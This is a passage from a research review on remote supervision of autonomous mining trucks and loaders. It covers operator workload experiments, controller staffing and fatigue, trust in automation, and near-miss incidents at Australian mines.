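The abstract reports no significant difference in workload, but the detailed results show a significantly lower overall workload score for classifying the obstacle than for either of the other methods. The differences in time could be due to chance. Participants liked waypoints least, and some found them unintuitive, perhaps because they had no guidance on how many to set or how far apart to place them.

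Classifying an obstacle is easier for the operator partly because the vehicle must then find its own way. Classification is most useful when the vehicle has misinterpreted the scene. If the vehicle has interpreted the scene correctly but cannot find a route, the operator may still have to provide one. Nick and colleagues calculate that a follow-up with the same design would need at least 36 people, twice as many as they had.

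Another way to reduce workload is to make the scene easier to interpret. In *Improving road user perception in adverse weather*, Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues (2025) used data from a vehicle's sensors to highlight other road users on the operator's video. In their experiment, 34 people helped a vehicle turn left, sometimes in fog. The highlighting reduced collisions and improved situation awareness, especially in the fog.

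Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) found the same result in a second experiment, with 37 people, reported in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*. A simulated shuttle bus waited at a busy junction, unable to receive the traffic light's signal. The operator looked for a gap in the oncoming traffic and pressed a button to start the turn. Each person made 24 turns, with and without fog (25 metres' visibility), with and without boxes drawn around the relevant road users, and from three camera positions.

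Fog raised mental demand and caused more collisions. The boxes lowered both, and with them operators performed about as well in fog as in clear weather. The boxes may help less in real fog, which can also impair the sensors that supply them. The camera position made no overall difference to workload or collisions.

The boxes also made people slower to decide. People may have been checking more carefully, or the extra shapes may have taken time to process. Across the experiment, quicker decisions were associated with more collisions, and Schrank and colleagues advise against giving remote operators time limits. That advice is hard to follow in a remote centre where other vehicles are waiting, because the queue puts operators under pressure to decide quickly.

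DLR's longer-term aim is an interface that adapts to the operator. Schrank's dissertation, *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface* (2026), reports lower workload and fewer collisions in poor visibility when the interface highlighted road users, but an interface that responds to the operator's state is still a proposal. Such an interface would need to detect workload more reliably than the software in the DLR experiments does. Its mistakes could also add to the workload, as Nick and colleagues warn that people need mental effort to find information again after a display has moved it.

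### From a laboratory session to a 12-hour shift

All these sessions were much shorter than a 12-hour shift, and participants spent only part of the time operating vehicles. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much, based on the number and average length of the tasks.

| Experiment | People | Whole session | Time on the remote task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with a memory test | 37 | about 2.5 hours | about 7 minutes |
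| Three ways of guiding a vehicle | 18 | 45 to 50 minutes | about 10 minutes |
| Left turns in fog | 37 | 1.5 to 2 hours | 24 to 48 minutes |
| Supervising ten trucks | 15 | about 1.5 hours | up to 1.5 hours |

Sessions as short as seven minutes cannot show how tired an operator will be in the eleventh hour of a night shift. In the memory-test experiment, blinking and eyelid opening did not change with workload, and the researchers suggest that the session was too short for fatigue to appear. In the Karlsruhe experiment, requests came only three to eight seconds apart, so participants had no time to disengage from the task.

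Inexperience may have made the work look harder than it would be for a trained operator. People in the Karlsruhe experiment got faster over their 18 requests, and someone who had done the job for a year would probably be faster still. The Scania employees might have missed fewer alerts if their introduction had lasted more than 15 minutes. Testing professionals could settle the question, but Schrank and colleagues found hardly any available to take part. Most volunteers were young or worked with technology. They also knew that a collision would hurt nobody, which may have made some of them reckless.

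The experiments are most useful for comparing one display or task with another, because each person tried the different conditions. Highlighting road users in fog should probably help late in a shift as well as early, though the size of the benefit may change. The findings on boredom probably also apply to a full shift, since people who are bored within 90 minutes are unlikely to become more alert over the next ten hours. It is less certain that operators would keep switching smoothly between tasks, because fatigue could make switching harder.

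The participants also worked alone at their desks. A mine controller has to deal with radio calls, colleagues and people in the pit while watching the machines, and none of these experiments measured that part of the workload.

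## Workload in mine control rooms

Mine controllers usually work 12-hour shifts. Most of what outsiders know about the work during these shifts comes from interviews and from researchers' observations in the control rooms.

*Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) gives the most detailed account. Over six years, Chirgwin observed seven control rooms at four mining companies in Australia, some running trucks with drivers and some running autonomous ones. She also interviewed more than 100 people, including 50 controllers. She had worked as a technician and project controller for a manufacturer's first autonomous haulage system in Australia, and six years later she returned to the same operation and worked as a controller for five months.

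The control rooms looked orderly to the researcher when she visited. She noticed how rarely the controllers rested only when she sat among them. But she also worked for the control rooms she was judging, and her data are confidential, so other researchers cannot check them.

### A controller's shift

A controller sends trucks to excavators and dumps, keeps the fleet to the day's production plan and responds when something goes wrong. With autonomous trucks, control room staff also take over some of the drivers' decisions, such as whether an object on the road is harmless.

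Chirgwin saw controllers take several radio calls an hour, many of which needed action. Meanwhile they watched several systems, responded to alarms, updated data and answered production questions by telephone and email. In the autonomous control rooms, a new task came up every few minutes, often before the controller had finished the previous one.

Her audit listed 232 tasks involved in running a mining fleet, not counting those of machine operators. The controller had some part in 122 of them, sometimes only as a person to consult or inform, and had to carry out 52. No other role had to carry out more than 17. The audit counts a two-minute task the same as a two-hour task, so it is a poor guide to how hard the job is. It also leaves out the many duties controllers had acquired that had nothing to do with running the fleet. When a company installed a system to monitor tyres, fuel, the weather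 or the level of a creek, the controller tended to end up watching it.

Every controller Chirgwin interviewed also had to report the shift's events manually and justify their actions, although the fleet software could record much of this automatically. Many thought the manual reports were meant to save somebody else time.

At mines with autonomous trucks, the builder maintains the virtual model and takes some of the radio calls. At the operation where Chirgwin worked, the company introduced builders after the growing fleet had overloaded its controllers. When she came back, the fleet was even larger, the controllers were running manned and autonomous trucks together, and their workload was higher than at the start.

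### Interruptions and sudden faults

A controller interviewed for Pascoe's doctoral thesis said of the new job that "it doesn't stop; it's relentless". The controller said that one person looked after 25 trucks on average, with one builder planning the work for all of them, whereas a manned mine had 40 drivers who could think for themselves. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote the interview in their 2024 review.

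A controller who supervises 25 trucks and does nothing else has 2.4 minutes per hour for each truck. Performance tends to suffer when a controller is busy 70% of the time, and staying below that level reduces the allowance to 1.7 minutes. A truck that runs without help uses none of this time, but a fault that takes 20 minutes to resolve uses the hourly allowance of about 12 trucks.

Several problems can also occur at once. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz's *Haul Truck Automation* (2022) describes supervisors who are busy monitoring when they suddenly face network outages, sliding trucks and broken-down machines. Some of these problems have a common cause. Heavy rain can make several trucks slide within an hour, and a network failure stops every truck that loses its connection.

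Routine requests add to the load when they interrupt other work. Control-room staff told researchers that interruptions caused them stress. For example, somebody may call to ask for access to the site while a builder is working on the mine model, which takes sustained concentration. The trucks follow this model, and a builder who loses their place could leave a mistake in it.

Requests reach the control room by radio, telephone and in person. A grader driver on the radio cannot tell that the controller is already on the telephone, or how long the previous request will take. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues warn that this can cause frustration and conflict as well as overload. Good relations between controllers and the people making requests help, but they are harder to build when people rarely meet and when the controller has little experience of working in the pit.

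Some of the extra work is outside the control room. *From truck driver to systems engineer* reports on interviews with employees at a Western Australian mine. The employees drove trucks far less than before, but they had new tasks such as calling trucks into the loading area. A study of controllers alone will miss any workload that automation has moved to people in the pit.

### Three loaders or four at Northparkes

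Crews could choose their own workload at Northparkes, the underground mine where operators drive each loader remotely to fill its bucket. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues visited the mine and interviewed operators, safety staff and the manager of the automation project. That manager worked for the mine and co-wrote the paper, so it is partly an insider's account of a success.

The mine had been testing remotely driven and autonomous loaders since 1998, and began installing its current system in 2010. Each operator has three screens. One controls the overall system, another shows where the loaders are, and the third shows video from a loader beside a diagram of its surroundings. Besides filling buckets, operators change the order of loading points when a loader breaks down, set lower speeds on damaged stretches of road and talk to the underground crew by radio.

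Managers let the crews decide how many loaders one person should run. The crews found that one person could run four, but the mental load was too tiring, so they settled on three.

The fan-out formula helps explain why one loader made such a difference. If one person can keep at most four loaders working, each loader takes a quarter of the operator's time, and running all four leaves no time for anything else. Three loaders take 75%, which leaves 25% for breakdowns, radio calls and rest. The paper gives no timings, so this is only an estimate, but 75% is close to the 70% limit from other research.

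Running fewer loaders per person may have added very little to the mine's staffing costs. Three operators typically ran nine loaders between them. Two operators running four loaders each could have covered only eight, so the mine would still have needed a third operator.

Some crews gave each operator three loaders of their own, and others let any operator take any loader. Sharing should shorten the wait when two of one person's loaders need help at once, but it adds switching time when an operator takes over somebody else's loader. The paper does not report which arrangement worked better.

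Alarms also added work. Operators had to acknowledge every fault message, including many that were useful to engineers setting up the loaders but irrelevant to daily operation. They became so used to these messages that, at least once, an operator failed to react to a critical error, with potentially serious consequences. The mine reduced the number of alarms.

After watching Scania employees supervise ten simulated trucks, researchers recommended making operators confirm each alert. Operators at the Northparkes mine already had to confirm each alert, and one still missed a critical error. Confirmation is therefore unlikely to help unless most alerts deserve attention.

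Operators also asked for information they lacked. Loaders kept hitting the tunnel walls while operators were filling buckets remotely. At their suggestion, the system used the loader's laser scanners to show by a change of colour when a wall was close, and also braked automatically to prevent a collision. A new sensor warned of spinning wheels, which operators had found hard to detect from the surface. However, they kept the loaders' microphones switched off because the noise was more of a nuisance than a help.

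Daily production rose by 23%, partly because the loaders could keep working through blasting and shift changes. That figure covers the whole automation project, so it does not show how much the smaller workload or the quieter alarms contributed.

One person can sometimes supervise more than three machines. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues' 2024 review describes an operation where one person supervises up to four semi-autonomous dozers, which need attention less often than loaders do. But even three dozers can be too many when one has a fault, as at Wilpinjong in 2019, where a dozer hit an excavator while the operator was attending to another machine. MSHRAC, a committee that advises the US government's mining safety researchers, has listed the maximum number of alarms and decisions per operator as a question for research.

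### Missed breaks and the shortage of controllers

In control rooms on mine sites, Chirgwin commonly saw controllers go up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, and sometimes they went the whole shift. Many ate at their desks, and several fell asleep there although the company provided sleep pods. Controllers often arrived before the production crews and left after them.

Some controllers skipped breaks because they were absorbed in getting the best results from the fleet, but often they skipped them because nobody was free to take over. When they did take one, another controller or a supervisor had to do two jobs, and the first controller usually came back early.

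Of the 50 controllers Chirgwin interviewed, 38 reported health problems, including migraines, urinary tract infections and weight gain. She suspects that delayed toilet breaks, skipped meals and shift work contributed in some cases, but she does not claim that the job caused the problems. Without a comparison group, such as truck drivers on the same roster, we cannot tell how unusual these numbers are.

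Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe the staffing problem as a vicious cycle. Autonomous fleets grew faster than companies could recruit and train controllers, so the existing controllers took on more work. Some burned out and left, which increased the load on those who stayed. Chirgwin's conference paper, *The Future of Skills in Mining Automation Control Rooms*, also links the shortage to the demands of the work and to systems poorly suited to their users.

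Training also suffered because companies were often unwilling to lose production by releasing controllers for courses. Experienced controllers from manned operations often waited two or three months for training on the autonomous system. They learned much of the job from colleagues who had learned it the same way, so new recruits took time from the controllers they were hired to relieve.

By a rough calculation, if one controller resigned at BHP's South Flank mine, the others would have to work 14% more hours until a replacement was ready. The trade magazine MINE reports that South Flank has 41 autonomous trucks. At 25 trucks per controller, the mine needs two controllers on duty. Covering both desks day and night takes eight people if each works 12-hour shifts on half the days of the year, so a resignation would leave seven people to cover the same hours. The eight don't include cover for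 holidays, illness, training or breaks.

Burnout is probably only part of the reason controllers leave. Most of those Chirgwin interviewed liked the job, but many saw no way to advance and were studying in their own time to get into other work. She inferred high turnover from the lack of relief staff and gives no resignation figures. It is therefore hard to say whether a lighter workload or a better career path would keep more controllers.

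### Does automation lower or raise workload?

Several controllers who had run both kinds of fleet told Chirgwin that they had expected automation to make their work easier, but that their workload, mental load and communication duties had all increased.

Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas (2026) found more divided opinions at an underground mine with autonomous loaders. For *Assessing Situation Awareness in Automated Mining Systems to Improve Safety and Productivity*, a World Mining Congress paper, they interviewed ten people, five of them control-room operators, and observed the work for three days. One operator found the mental workload much the same as in manual operation. Another found it higher in the control room because concentrating was difficult after long periods of monitoring. A third said underground conditions had put more pressure on them during manual work.

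Some operators at this mine ran one loader and others ran up to three, which may explain part of the difference. Wi-Fi failures repeatedly interrupted work during the visit. The alarms were only visual, so an operator who looked away could miss one.

Lund's *What happens to work when mining technology becomes autonomous?* follows the introduction of autonomous haulage at an open-pit mine in northern Sweden. *Autonomy for whom?*, a case study from Luleå University of Technology, reports that autonomous haulage made operators' tasks more varied but also more standardised and bound by procedures. Operators had less contact with other people, and the researchers saw a risk of isolation. The university's *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation* (2026), which summarises Lund's doctoral thesis, describes less manual work but more responsibility for monitoring, analysing and intervening.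 These qualitative findings describe how the work changed but do not show whether the total workload rose or fell.

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different jobs:

| Study | Whose work | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirgwin | Controllers of autonomous trucks | Controllers of manned trucks | Higher workload |
| Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues | Control-room operators of loaders | Manual loader operation | Operators disagreed |
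| *Autonomy for whom?* | Operators in autonomous haulage | Work before automation | More varied, more rule-bound, less social |
| Burgess-Limerick and colleagues | Remote loader operators at Northparkes | The same job with four loaders | Three loaders were less tiring |

A loader driver who moves to a control room escapes the heat, noise and vibration but may have to look after three machines. A truck controller already managed a whole fleet and now also makes decisions that drivers used to make. Automation can thus reduce the total human work at a mine while increasing the controller's share. A comparison of controllers misses the largest reduction in workload, which is among truck drivers, because their jobs are eliminated.

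Chirgwin's comparison also includes changes that automation did not require. Companies combined manned and autonomous fleets, added monitoring systems and left shifts short of staff. Controllers of manned trucks also described their workload as high. Automation itself probably still adds some workload, since somebody has to take over the drivers' decisions, but her study cannot separate this increase from the effects of poor staffing. Li, Xia and Bentley (2025), in *The paradoxical effects of emerging mining technologies*, likewise found that the way a company manages the change is critical to how new technology affects working conditions.

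Chirgwin looked for signs of stress and changes of mood, and the other studies relied mainly on what people said. Giving controllers of both kinds of fleet a NASA-TLX questionnaire at several points in a shift would make the comparison much firmer.

### Moving controllers to distant cities

A city control room lets people work for a mine without living in a camp or flying in and out. One mine in Burgess-Limerick and colleagues' 2024 review supervises loaders from both the site and the company's city office, so that staff who cannot work a fly-in fly-out roster can stay with the company. This could ease the shortage of controllers.

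Chirgwin found the benefits to controllers disappointing. Breaks seemed to improve at one city centre, but most shift crews there were still short of staff. Controllers who had lived a few minutes from work at the mine camp now commuted for more than 30 minutes each way. Public transport did not fit their shifts, so most drove home after 12 hours at a desk. Work and travel left them less than 11 hours a day for sleep and everything else. The move also seemed to have reduced the controllers' authority to make decisions.

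Distance makes it harder for controllers and people in the pit to know each other and to share information about the roads. Senior controllers told Chirgwin that mining experience helped in the job, but a company that recruits in a city may find fewer people who have it. Some underground mines keep the loader control room underground because this helps operators communicate with the rest of the crew.

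Operators can become isolated even when the control room is at the mine. At the site that Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues studied, control-room operators felt cut off because the underground crew worked a different shift. The operators seldom spoke to the people driving manual loaders unless a task required it. Their supervisor started each shift in the control room, spent most of it underground and came back a few hours before the end. This kept the supervisor in touch with both groups, but it would be impossible if the control room were 1,500 km away.

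### Remedies in use and remedies on paper

The best evidence for practical remedies comes from Northparkes, where operators tried the smaller workload and the shorter list of alarms in daily work. The mine also involved operators early. Representatives of everyone affected spent three days working out how automation would change each task in the mine. Later, operators kept a list of faults and requests for the designers, and the manufacturer had staff on site to respond.

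Lund also recommends involving operators much earlier in development. Evidence from Northparkes supports that advice, but it comes from a single mine that researchers chose because its automation had succeeded. Comparing Northparkes with the mines that gave up on autonomous loaders would show whether those mines had consulted their operators less.

At automated longwalls, where a machine cuts coal along a wide underground face, miners rotate between the surface control room and underground work on different shifts. This spreads the mentally demanding desk work among more people and maintains their knowledge of the mine. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues consider it beneficial but report no measurements of workload or fatigue. Rotation depends on having underground jobs, and further automation will remove some of them.

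Adding builders has had mixed results because the fleet kept growing. Any remedy that frees a controller's time can fail the same way if the company uses that time to add trucks.

Ending manual reports where the fleet software already holds the data looks like an easy improvement, but Chirgwin does not describe a control room that tried it. Specific training for controllers is also largely unproven. Australia had no nationally recognised course for control-room work until the end of her research.

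Relief controllers would deal with missed breaks most directly. If each controller needs 90 minutes of breaks in a 12-hour shift, one relief controller can cover six desks in nine hours. At a mine with two desks, that person would be needed for only three hours, which makes the post hard to justify. A city-based control centre that runs several mines could share one relief controller among them, if that person knew each mine well enough to take over its trucks. Of the seven control rooms Chirgwin observed, none consistently had enough skilled controllers to provide this cover.

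## Trust in the machine, too much and too little

A controller with 25 trucks cannot watch them all at once and chooses which ones to check based partly on trust. People in the pit make a similar choice when they decide whether to wait for a driverless truck at an intersection.

### Use, misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can mean failing to notice its faults. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. They considered it difficult to predict whether people will use automation, because trust, workload and risk can all influence the decision, these influences interact, and people differ widely.

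Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of misuse and disuse. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit. In a mine, driving in front of a truck because it always stops would be misuse, and a controller who keeps halting trucks that are running safely would be an example of disuse.

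According to Lee and See, trust matters when the outcome is uncertain and a person could lose something by relying on the machine. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but whether the person acts on that intention depends on circumstances. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Another may have to rely on it because the view is poor, as a participant in the ten-truck study did. Logs of operators' actions are therefore an unreliable record of their beliefs about the machine.

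### How trust forms and fades

People judge a machine on three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine has done so far, which a light-vehicle driver knows well after watching a truck brake a hundred times. Process is how the machine works, for example that the truck finds obstacles with laser scanners and radar. Purpose is what its designers built it to do. A new worker may know only the purpose, from training, and has to trust the truck before seeing much of its performance. Workers also learn from one another. In one experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that overstated the alarms' reliability counteracted the effect.

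Trust falls after a fault and recovers gradually once the machine works properly again. Lee and Moray, who studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant in the early 1990s, found that a first-order differential equation described these changes. In its simplest form, such an equation is:

rate of change of trust = (trust the machine now deserves − present trust) ÷ time constant

The time constant is the time a person's trust takes to cover 63% of the distance to its new level. Suppose a controller has a time constant of 20 working hours, and rain makes the roads slippery for two hours. When the roads dry, the controller's trust has moved only about 10% of the way to where it should have been. With a time constant of half an hour, it would have moved 98% of the way. The 20-hour figure is invented, but the example shows how trust built up over months can be badly out of date during a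 short change in conditions.

Lee and Moray's equation explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in how operators relied on the automation, but it leaves out some of the reasons trust may not change when reliability does. An operator who switches a machine to manual control can no longer see whether the automation would have coped, which may be why trust did not fully recover in these experiments even after reliability improved. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up with very different levels, because the one who uses the automation sees it work and trusts it more, while the one who avoids it learns nothing about how well it works.

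Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant error, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A truck that slides every time on the same freshly watered ramp may therefore be easier to work with than one that slides occasionally, because staff can slow it down on that ramp.

### Why average trust says little about safety

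*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as trust that exactly matches a system's capabilities and performance. A person's trust can match them on average and still be dangerously wrong in particular conditions.

A truck might reliably detect other vehicles but be unable to sense a wet road. It would detect a light vehicle in its path equally well, and brake equally promptly, on wet and dry roads. It would nearly always stop in time on a dry road, but might slide on a wet one. The table uses invented figures for such a truck and for two light-vehicle drivers, and assumes nine encounters on dry roads for every one on a wet road.

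| | Dry road | Wet road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the truck stops in time | 98% | 70% | 95% |
| How often driver A expects it to | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| How often driver B expects it to | 90% | 60% | 87% |

Driver A's average is exactly right, but on a wet road A expects the truck to fail five times in 100, when it actually fails 30 times. Driver B would look distrustful in a survey and probably waits unnecessarily at some dry intersections, but B is the safer driver on the wet road, where a mistake could kill.

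Lee and See define resolution as how far a person's trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine (functional specificity) or its capability at a particular moment (temporal specificity). Experiments give some evidence that trust can be functionally specific, because a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

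Somebody watching from a light vehicle has a harder time separating a truck's functions, because detecting, braking and gripping the road all look like a single stop. A hundred stops on dry roads are good evidence that the truck detects vehicles, but almost no evidence of how it will stop in the rain.

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate statements on a scale. To use these ratings for safety, a mine would have to ask about each function and condition separately, then compare the answers with the trucks' record. Testing workers for a trusting personality would be a poor substitute. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. People inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine.

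### The January 2018 near miss

The clearest candidate for over-trust in the Western Australian incident summaries dates from January 2018. An autonomous truck was approaching an intersection on a haul road, and its permission line showed it was about to turn right. As it slowed and began to turn, a light vehicle entered the intersection from the opposite direction. The truck detected the risk of a collision, braked and stopped. The light vehicle drove on and passed less than ten metres from it. The driver had broken the pit's give-way rule and did not stop, make a mayday call or report the incident to a supervisor. The summary's account is based on replays of the event.

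Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone could pass so close to a haul truck without noticing it. They think the driver more likely trusted the truck to stop and deliberately drove in front of it. If the truck had also lost traction, they add, someone could plausibly have died. An incident in February 2016 supports this last point, because another autonomous truck braked hard on a recently watered road and slid about 20 metres, twice the distance between the two vehicles in 2018.

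However, inattention is more plausible than they allow. In December 2014, a light vehicle and an autonomous truck stopped about four metres apart at a Y-shaped intersection. Investigators found that the light-vehicle driver had been concentrating on the site awareness screen, which was between the front seats and out of the driver's normal field of view. Drivers can evidently get very close to a haul truck while looking at something else. In the 2014 collision described by WorkSafe WA, the water-cart driver did not know which way the truck was going to turn, so trust in its brakes played little part.

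The driver may also have noticed the truck late and decided that it was safer to clear the intersection than to stop in front of it. Habit could have played a part too. On Australian public roads, where traffic keeps left, a vehicle turning right gives way to oncoming traffic. If the mine's traffic also kept left, a driver following this rule would have expected the truck to wait. The failure to report the incident does not help to choose between these explanations, because the driver may have seen nothing to report or may have kept quiet about a deliberate risk.

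A collision in March 2016 shows that some drivers do knowingly enter a truck's path. The driver of a water cart wetting part of a pit saw an autonomous truck on the screen, judged that there was enough room and continued. The truck braked, its wheels locked and the two machines collided. Even this driver may have been relying on their own judgement of the gap rather than on the truck's brakes.

The 2018 case lacks the driver's account. Investigators went further after a minor collision in November 2017 between an autonomous shuttle and a lorry reversing into an alley. According to Automotive Fleet's *NTSB Ends Investigation Into Accident With a Fully Autonomous Vehicle*, the US National Transportation Safety Board identified two main factors. The lorry driver was mistaken about how the shuttle would behave, and the shuttle's attendant was not in a position to take manual control.

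Over-trust is therefore a reasonable but unproven explanation of the January 2018 near miss. Replays could test it on a larger scale. If drivers are counting on automatic braking, they should cut in front of driverless trucks more often than in front of manned ones at the same intersections, and the difference should grow as they gain experience. Inattention should affect both kinds of truck about equally. The two causes need different remedies. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend teaching workers what the trucks cannot do and enforcing the give-way rules, which would reduce deliberate risks. If a driver was instead looking at a badly placed screen, the remedy is to move it.

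### Suspicion of a dispatch system

Mine workers can also have good reasons for distrust. *Analysis of the Interaction between Human Operator and Automated Dispatch*, by Stahl, Donmez and Jamieson, covers a study of an open-pit gold mine in Nevada in the summer of 2011. The trucks had drivers, but software chose each truck's destination and showed it on a touchscreen in the cab. In an earlier study of two gold mines, the same researchers had found that drivers were unhappy with such systems and considered them inflexible and hard to operate.

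The researchers spent 20 days at the Nevada mine, collected 86 questionnaires and held four group discussions with five drivers each. Average trust was 5.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, or "slightly agree". Drivers also tended to agree with the assignments they received (5.27). But the statement that the system reacted well to sudden changes scored 3.86, the lowest in the questionnaire. It was not one of the six trust statements, so a manager who looked only at the trust score would have missed the drivers' main complaint.

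The drivers explained that a shovel regularly has to move along the rock face, often after a bulldozer has cleared the ground, which can take several minutes. The software did not allow for this and kept sending trucks, which idled in line until their drivers asked for other assignments. It also did not respond when spilled rock or a slippery surface made drivers avoid part of a road. The feature they liked best was being able to request a new assignment (6.31), although they thought confirmation took too long.

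These ratings look more like specific trust than general suspicion. Drivers accepted the software's routine decisions but doubted it in situations where they had seen it fail. Stahl and colleagues suggest that trust stayed fairly high because drivers expected these failures and knew how to compensate for them. This fits the finding that predictable faults reduce trust less.

Drivers expressed much harsher opinions in the discussions than in the questionnaires. Those in the discussion groups often said they disagreed with their assignments, whereas the questionnaires showed general agreement. The groups began with a ten-minute talk meant to make participants think about automation, while the other drivers filled in their forms at the end of a weekly crew meeting. The talk may have encouraged complaints, or the forms may have recorded resignation among drivers who could not change the system.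 Either way, a difference of half a point between two mines' trust scores could easily come from the method of asking.

After a poor assignment, the driver usually waits a few minutes in a queue and can see the stationary shovel through the windscreen. A controller in a distant city cannot see the shovel or the wet road, and so has fewer chances to learn when to doubt the software.

### How workload and trust affect each other

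Trust reduces workload because people spend less time checking the machine. Distrust adds work. Lee and See cite a study of automated hazard signs in which drivers who trusted neither the signs nor their own judgement had a higher workload. Olsen and Wood's robot operators gave short, easy goals to robots they distrusted, so they had to return to those robots sooner.

Workload also affects how people rely on a machine. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, or inadequate checking of automation, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all its failures. People who also had other tasks and used highly reliable automation missed more of them.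 Researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with experienced pilots and rare faults to check whether inexperience or an unrealistic number of failures had caused the result.

Someone who trusts a machine checks it less, notices fewer of its faults and so can come to trust it even more. In one flight simulation, people were substantially better at detecting later failures after the monitoring task was handed back to them for ten minutes. A mine could try something similar by having controllers occasionally inspect one truck closely, though they often do not have the time.

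An operator can miss a failure without having trusted the machine too much. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that operators may be dividing their attention sensibly, weighing the effort of looking against the chance of finding a fault. If one truck in a fleet fails once a year and another fails every day, a good controller will rarely look at the first and will probably miss its failure. To show complacency, researchers would have to establish how often the operator should have looked, given the failure rate and the possible harm, and then show that the operator looked less often. Operators can also miss failures because they trust warnings too little. At Northparkes, for example, an operator missed a critical error among messages that seldom mattered.

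Two robot experiments published in 2026 measured workload and trust together. In the first, *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Bristol operated a robot arm in Genoa to wipe a surface, as a worker might when testing a nuclear plant for contamination. Each person used a joystick, a touchscreen and a single click that started an automatic routine. Average NASA-TLX workload scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 52 for the joystick, 43 for the touchscreen and 31 for the automatic routine.

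People with a higher workload tended to have lower trust. The correlation was −0.49, so differences in one measure account for about a quarter of the differences in the other. A statistical model inferred trust from participants' performance and bodily signals, not from their own ratings. The workload index combined skin conductance, blinking and facial temperature. Because both measures use bodily signals, part of the correlation may come from how the researchers calculated them. Skill could explain some of the rest, since skilled people find the task easier and also perform better, which affects inferred trust.

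The comparison between interfaces also shows that higher workload does not always mean lower trust. The joystick was more demanding than the touchscreen and took longer, with a median time to finish of 5.38 minutes against 2.50, but inferred trust was slightly higher with the joystick. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that people were still getting used to the touchscreen.

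In the second experiment, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues asked eight pairs of people to carry out a rescue in a simulated nuclear power plant (*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, 2026). One partner flew a drone and the other drove a ground robot. Each pair worked in three arrangements, in random order.

| Arrangement | NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | Trust rating | Collisions per trial |
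|---|---|---|---|
| Same room, shared display | 38.2 | 5.90 | 0.9 |
| Separate places, shared display | 57.7 | 4.88 | 3.0 |
| Same room, individual displays | 42.0 | 5.74 | 3.3 |

Separating the partners raised their workload and lowered their trust. The experiment cannot show that the higher workload caused the lower trust, because separation may have affected each independently. Kenan and colleagues report no direct correlation between the two. It is also unclear whom or what the participants trusted. The ratings included "moral trust", which makes more sense for a human partner than for a drone.

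The last row of the table matters more for safety. With individual displays, pairs had more than three times as many collisions as with a shared display, and they answered 69% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 91%. Their trust hardly changed, and the difference could be due to chance. A supervisor who relied on trust ratings would not have noticed that the work had become much more dangerous.

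Neither experiment involved mining vehicles or professional operators. A mine controller supervises many machines for hours and seldom steers any of them, so these effects may be much larger or smaller in a control room. The separation of the partners is the closest parallel to mining, since companies are moving controllers away from the people they work with in the pit.

### Showing when the machine is unsure

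One way to help operators know when to doubt a machine is to display its uncertainty. A truck's symbol on the controller's map could change colour when its sensors disagree, or the map could shade roads where traction is doubtful. Such a display should make trust more specific, in Lee and See's terms, because the operator could pay more attention to one truck without doubting the whole fleet. Lee and See caution that making information available is not enough to produce appropriate trust, and that it must also suit how people form judgements.

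An uncertainty display can show only the uncertainty that the software calculates, which is a serious limitation in the wet-road case. If a truck cannot sense water on the road, its display will show the same confidence in rain as in sun, and this would encourage over-trust when the road is wet. Information about the water has to come from another source, such as a rain gauge, a record of where the water cart has been or a report from someone in the pit. At the Nevada mine, 51 of the 86 drivers who returned questionnaires wanted to be able to enter changes in road conditions, and 40 wanted to enter changes in the weather. Stahl and colleagues proposed using drivers as sensors for the dispatch system. Driverless haulage removes most of those drivers, so the crews of graders, water carts and light vehicles would have to report these changes instead.

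The display would also be one more thing to watch in a control room that already has too many screens and alarms. If half the fleet shows a warning on an ordinary day, controllers will learn to ignore the warnings. The warning threshold therefore has to depend on both the software's uncertainty and the number of trucks a controller can check.

A fair test would simulate a fleet in which some trucks become unreliable in particular conditions, and record which trucks the operators check. A good display should lead operators to check the unreliable trucks more and the others less. A display that only made them warier of every truck would lower their average trust and add to their workload without helping them find the truck that was about to slide.

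## How a remote operator misses a danger on screen

Knowing which machine to doubt helps only if the operator looks at it in time and understands what the screen shows. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) set out the theory of situation awareness that researchers commonly use to analyse how operators miss dangers. In a mine, its three steps might be perceiving a dozer and an excavator, understanding that the excavator is in the dozer's path, and foreseeing that the dozer will hit it in a few seconds. According to Endsley, critical limits on this process include attention and working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment.

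### How distance weakens each step

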